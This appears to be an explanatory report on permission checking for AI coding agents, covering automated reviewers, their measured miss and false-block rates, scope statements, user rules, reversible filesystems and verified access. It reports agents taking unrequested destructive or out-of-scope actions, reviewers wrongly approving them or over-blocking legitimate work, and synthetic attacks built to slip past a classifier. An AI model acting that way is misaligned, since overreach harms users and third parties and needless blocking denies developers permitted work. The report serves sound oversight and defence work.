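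A system can check an action without prompting the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user in the default mode. An automatic reviewer instead approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

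Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode allows file searches and actions covered by a narrow allow rule without further review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which could persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't see the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

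In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for harmless actions from its employees' work and for real cases where Claude went beyond what an employee wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

If Hanne's agent took 200 harmless actions like these in a day, the quick decision alone would wrongly block about 17, and the full process would wrongly block about one. But the full process misses more than twice as many overreaching actions as the quick decision does. Its true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%, because the estimate is based on only 52 cases.

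In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few people seem to do so. Testers in its experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

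The classifier has improved since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, but in a set it never saw, the updated classifier still caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

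OpenAI and Cursor offer similar reviewers. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe Cursor's reviewer, which can open a project's files before it decides. This helps when a command runs a script whose contents can't be guessed from its name. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from internal work and on synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran the same cases several times, because a decision that changes from run to run usually means the reviewer's instructions are unclear.

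| Reviewer | Blocks in ordinary work | Dangerous actions missed in the company's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Codex | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions, including correct blocks | Not given |

These figures can't rank the products, because each company chose its own cases and denominators.

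### Harm in flagged sessions

Auto mode also had a lower rate of serious unrequested harm in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work, at 2.4% of sessions compared with 6.3% in manual mode. Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored it 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, which meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

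This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and the sessions came only from accounts that had opted in. Including only flagged sessions could produce the whole gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in each mode. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic could largely resolve this by publishing the numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode.

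### Saying what the agent may touch

An automatic reviewer can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose files it could delete.

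The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 that were out of scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule that the action broke was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, for example by naming their owner. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, they missed 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat test without the added sentence. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions, and Claude Code's false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in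 384 runs.

These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas Hanne's would sometimes leave something out. Still, writing "delete only test files that I created" would take her only a few seconds and less attention than checking 20 deletions. Clear limits don't prevent every error, though. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

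### Rules that users write in advance

In Yan's experiment, people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group of 35 set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Participants who set rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for the group that approved every action. But their overall blocking rate for overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

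Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. These users approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Setting rules may have made them feel protected already, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

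Yan assigned some of the people in this group after random assignment had ended. The gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among the original participants alone, but only 16 of them had written rules. The setting was also artificial, since nobody's own money or data was at risk.

The private-information rules suggest a better use of rules. Every action they covered in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they had no way of knowing what the assistant would try to do. An employer often does know, and Hanne's can forbid the agent to send patients' results to outside addresses because no developer should ever approve that. For less clear cases, Yan suggests that software could propose a narrow rule after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to a single recipient.

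### Making actions reversible

A permission prompt requires Hanne to predict what a command will do. If she can undo the command, she can look at the result instead. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 incident reports, built a filesystem called YoloFS on this principle. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier version. Restoring files can't undo the agent having read a secret, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a protected file.

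The tests of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a command that checks code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, Claude Code accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. The user could still reject them before they reached the real files, but someone who accepts changes without reading them would lose data in all three.

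On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% vs. 98%) and interrupted the user less (0.4 vs. 0.9 times per task). A program answered the prompts and chose "allow" whenever it could, so this test measured interruptions but not how well people respond to them.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested YoloFS with a different model on 102 variants of the hidden-damage tasks. Damage remained in 35.3% of runs, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without any approval step. The agent went back to an earlier version in 66 runs. Damage remained in 33 of the other 36, although a user's final review might have caught some of it.

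YoloFS didn't help on a broader set of 682 tasks, where 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% without any approval. The difference is small enough to be chance. The researchers point out that an agent can't take back a password after sending it.

Their own system, Caper, checks a command's effects before accepting them. It runs the command in a container with no network access, and a separate model reads a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the previous state and gives the agent the reason. With Caper, 7.8% of the 102 hidden-damage tasks ended in harm.

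To measure false positives, Wu and colleagues gave each dangerous task a "safe twin", with the same request and command but a harmless program behind the command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins, while the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% when it could read the conversation but not the report of effects. The researchers designed both Caper and these tasks, so an independent test would be useful. But the gap is large enough to suggest that vendors should also try showing people a command's effects instead of its text.

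Reversible changes would suit Hanne's overnight coding, because she could review the night's work in the morning. They wouldn't protect a hospital if the agent had already sent it a faulty update.

### Verified access for blocked professionals

A better classifier can reduce refusals for many people at once. Anthropic's August update, for example, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. But a classifier can't always distinguish a security specialist from an attacker, so some providers also offer verified access, which depends on who the user is.

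OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme of this kind in February. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic was more restrictive at the time. Only about 40 organisations were getting access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

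Approved members of OpenAI's programme get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Members can't pass their access on to customers. Individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an account that has looser safeguards.

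Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three levels of access. Organisations that use its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while people on smaller plans can apply for one called Defense Access. Nobody needs the programme for everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws.

To find out whether members stopped working around refusals, a provider could compare each member's refusals and workarounds in the month before approval with those in the month after, rather than just counting members. It should also follow eligible specialists who didn't apply or whom it turned down. Suppose 100 specialists each work around three refusals a month. Forty get verified access and their average falls to 0.6, while the other 60 continue as before. Workarounds fall by 80% among members but by only 32% among all the specialists, from 300 to 204. The provider should publish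 both figures, along with how long applicants wait for a decision, since a specialist with a deadline may go elsewhere. It also needs to measure misuse by verified accounts, because fewer refusals could let more harmful requests through.

Hanne's toxicology request wouldn't qualify for a cybersecurity programme. Even if a similar scheme covered her field, she probably wouldn't apply over one refusal a month.

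### Testing whether a remedy worked

Hanne's employer wants to replace manual approval with automated review for its 60 developers. Before changing anything, it should collect baseline data for a full quarter and write down which measures it expects to improve, and by how much. It can then give automated review to a random half of the developers and keep the other half on manual approval for at least another quarter.

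Both halves need the same seeded tests. The test item should enter where the agent proposes an action, so that allow rules, the classifier and the user can all stop or allow it as usual. If a session is in bypass mode, the harness should record the item as missed without running it. Each half would provide about 100 independent items in a quarter, roughly enough to detect an improvement from 5% to 17%. Automated review should have a much larger effect than that.

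The analysis should keep every developer in the group to which the employer assigned them. Suppose automated review stops 80% of test items for 20 developers who keep using it, but ten others go back to bypass mode, which stops none, so the result for the whole group is 53%. Leaving out those ten would hide the main problem with the remedy, that a third of the developers switched it off.

The tests should include safe counterparts to the dangerous items. Yang and colleagues found that replacing Claude Code's usual reviewing model with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 to 1 out of 24. But Opus refused to give a decision whenever the process reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. Many developers who had to work with that reviewer would soon look for a way around it.

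The employer also has to check whether bypassing has moved somewhere else. This hypothetical result looks like a success if the employer considers only the bypass rate:

| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions on company machines | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Actions in bypass mode | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Bypass rate | 25% | 10% |
| Fewer actions than the other group | – | 20,000 |
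| Unchecked share if those 20,000 moved to personal tools | 25% | 28% |

The missing actions may have a harmless explanation, such as an agent that needs fewer steps. An anonymous survey and a check for unapproved tools would help the employer find out. The employer should also compare the number of broad allow rules in the two groups and confirm that the reviewer ran. OpenAI notes, for example, that a Codex session with approvals set to "never" leaves the automatic reviewer with nothing to review.

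The test should last at least two quarters, because developers may tolerate a new tool for a few weeks before they look for a way around it. Meanwhile, the employer can watch for the frustrations that lead people to bypass the tool. Trębacz and colleagues track how much delay the reviewer adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most often. If one harmless command causes most of the overrides, the employer can fix that before developers switch the reviewer off.

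### Should users be able to choose?

Many administrators can block bypass mode completely, and they have strong reasons to do so. When Hanne turns off her prompts, she puts at risk hospitals and patients who have no say in her decision. The German factory inspections also suggested that people who bypass a safeguard every day without an accident tend to underestimate the danger. Blocking the mode means that tired developers don't have to make the right choice every evening.

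Locks also cause problems. Gomes and McPeak report that some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of agent actions blocked. Developers who can't switch off such a system have a strong reason to stop using it. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid access policies, some too strict and others too loose, contributed to 130 of the 290 incidents and flaws they studied.

A lock can also leave users other ways around a safeguard. Auto mode's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. But Anthropic says users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves unless the administrator blocks those routes too. If an employer made automated review compulsory for everything, careful developers could no longer check high-stakes changes themselves, a practice Anthropic still recommends.

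The best policy is to block bypass mode where other people would suffer the harm, but only after giving users a safe way to do the same work. Hanne's employer should first set up a container for overnight jobs, without internet access or the customer's database password. Once her usual jobs run there, the employer can block bypass mode on laptops and leave manual approval available for releases. It should also allow emergency exceptions with a named approver and an end time, as process plants do, so that Hanne has an approved option if the container fails one night.
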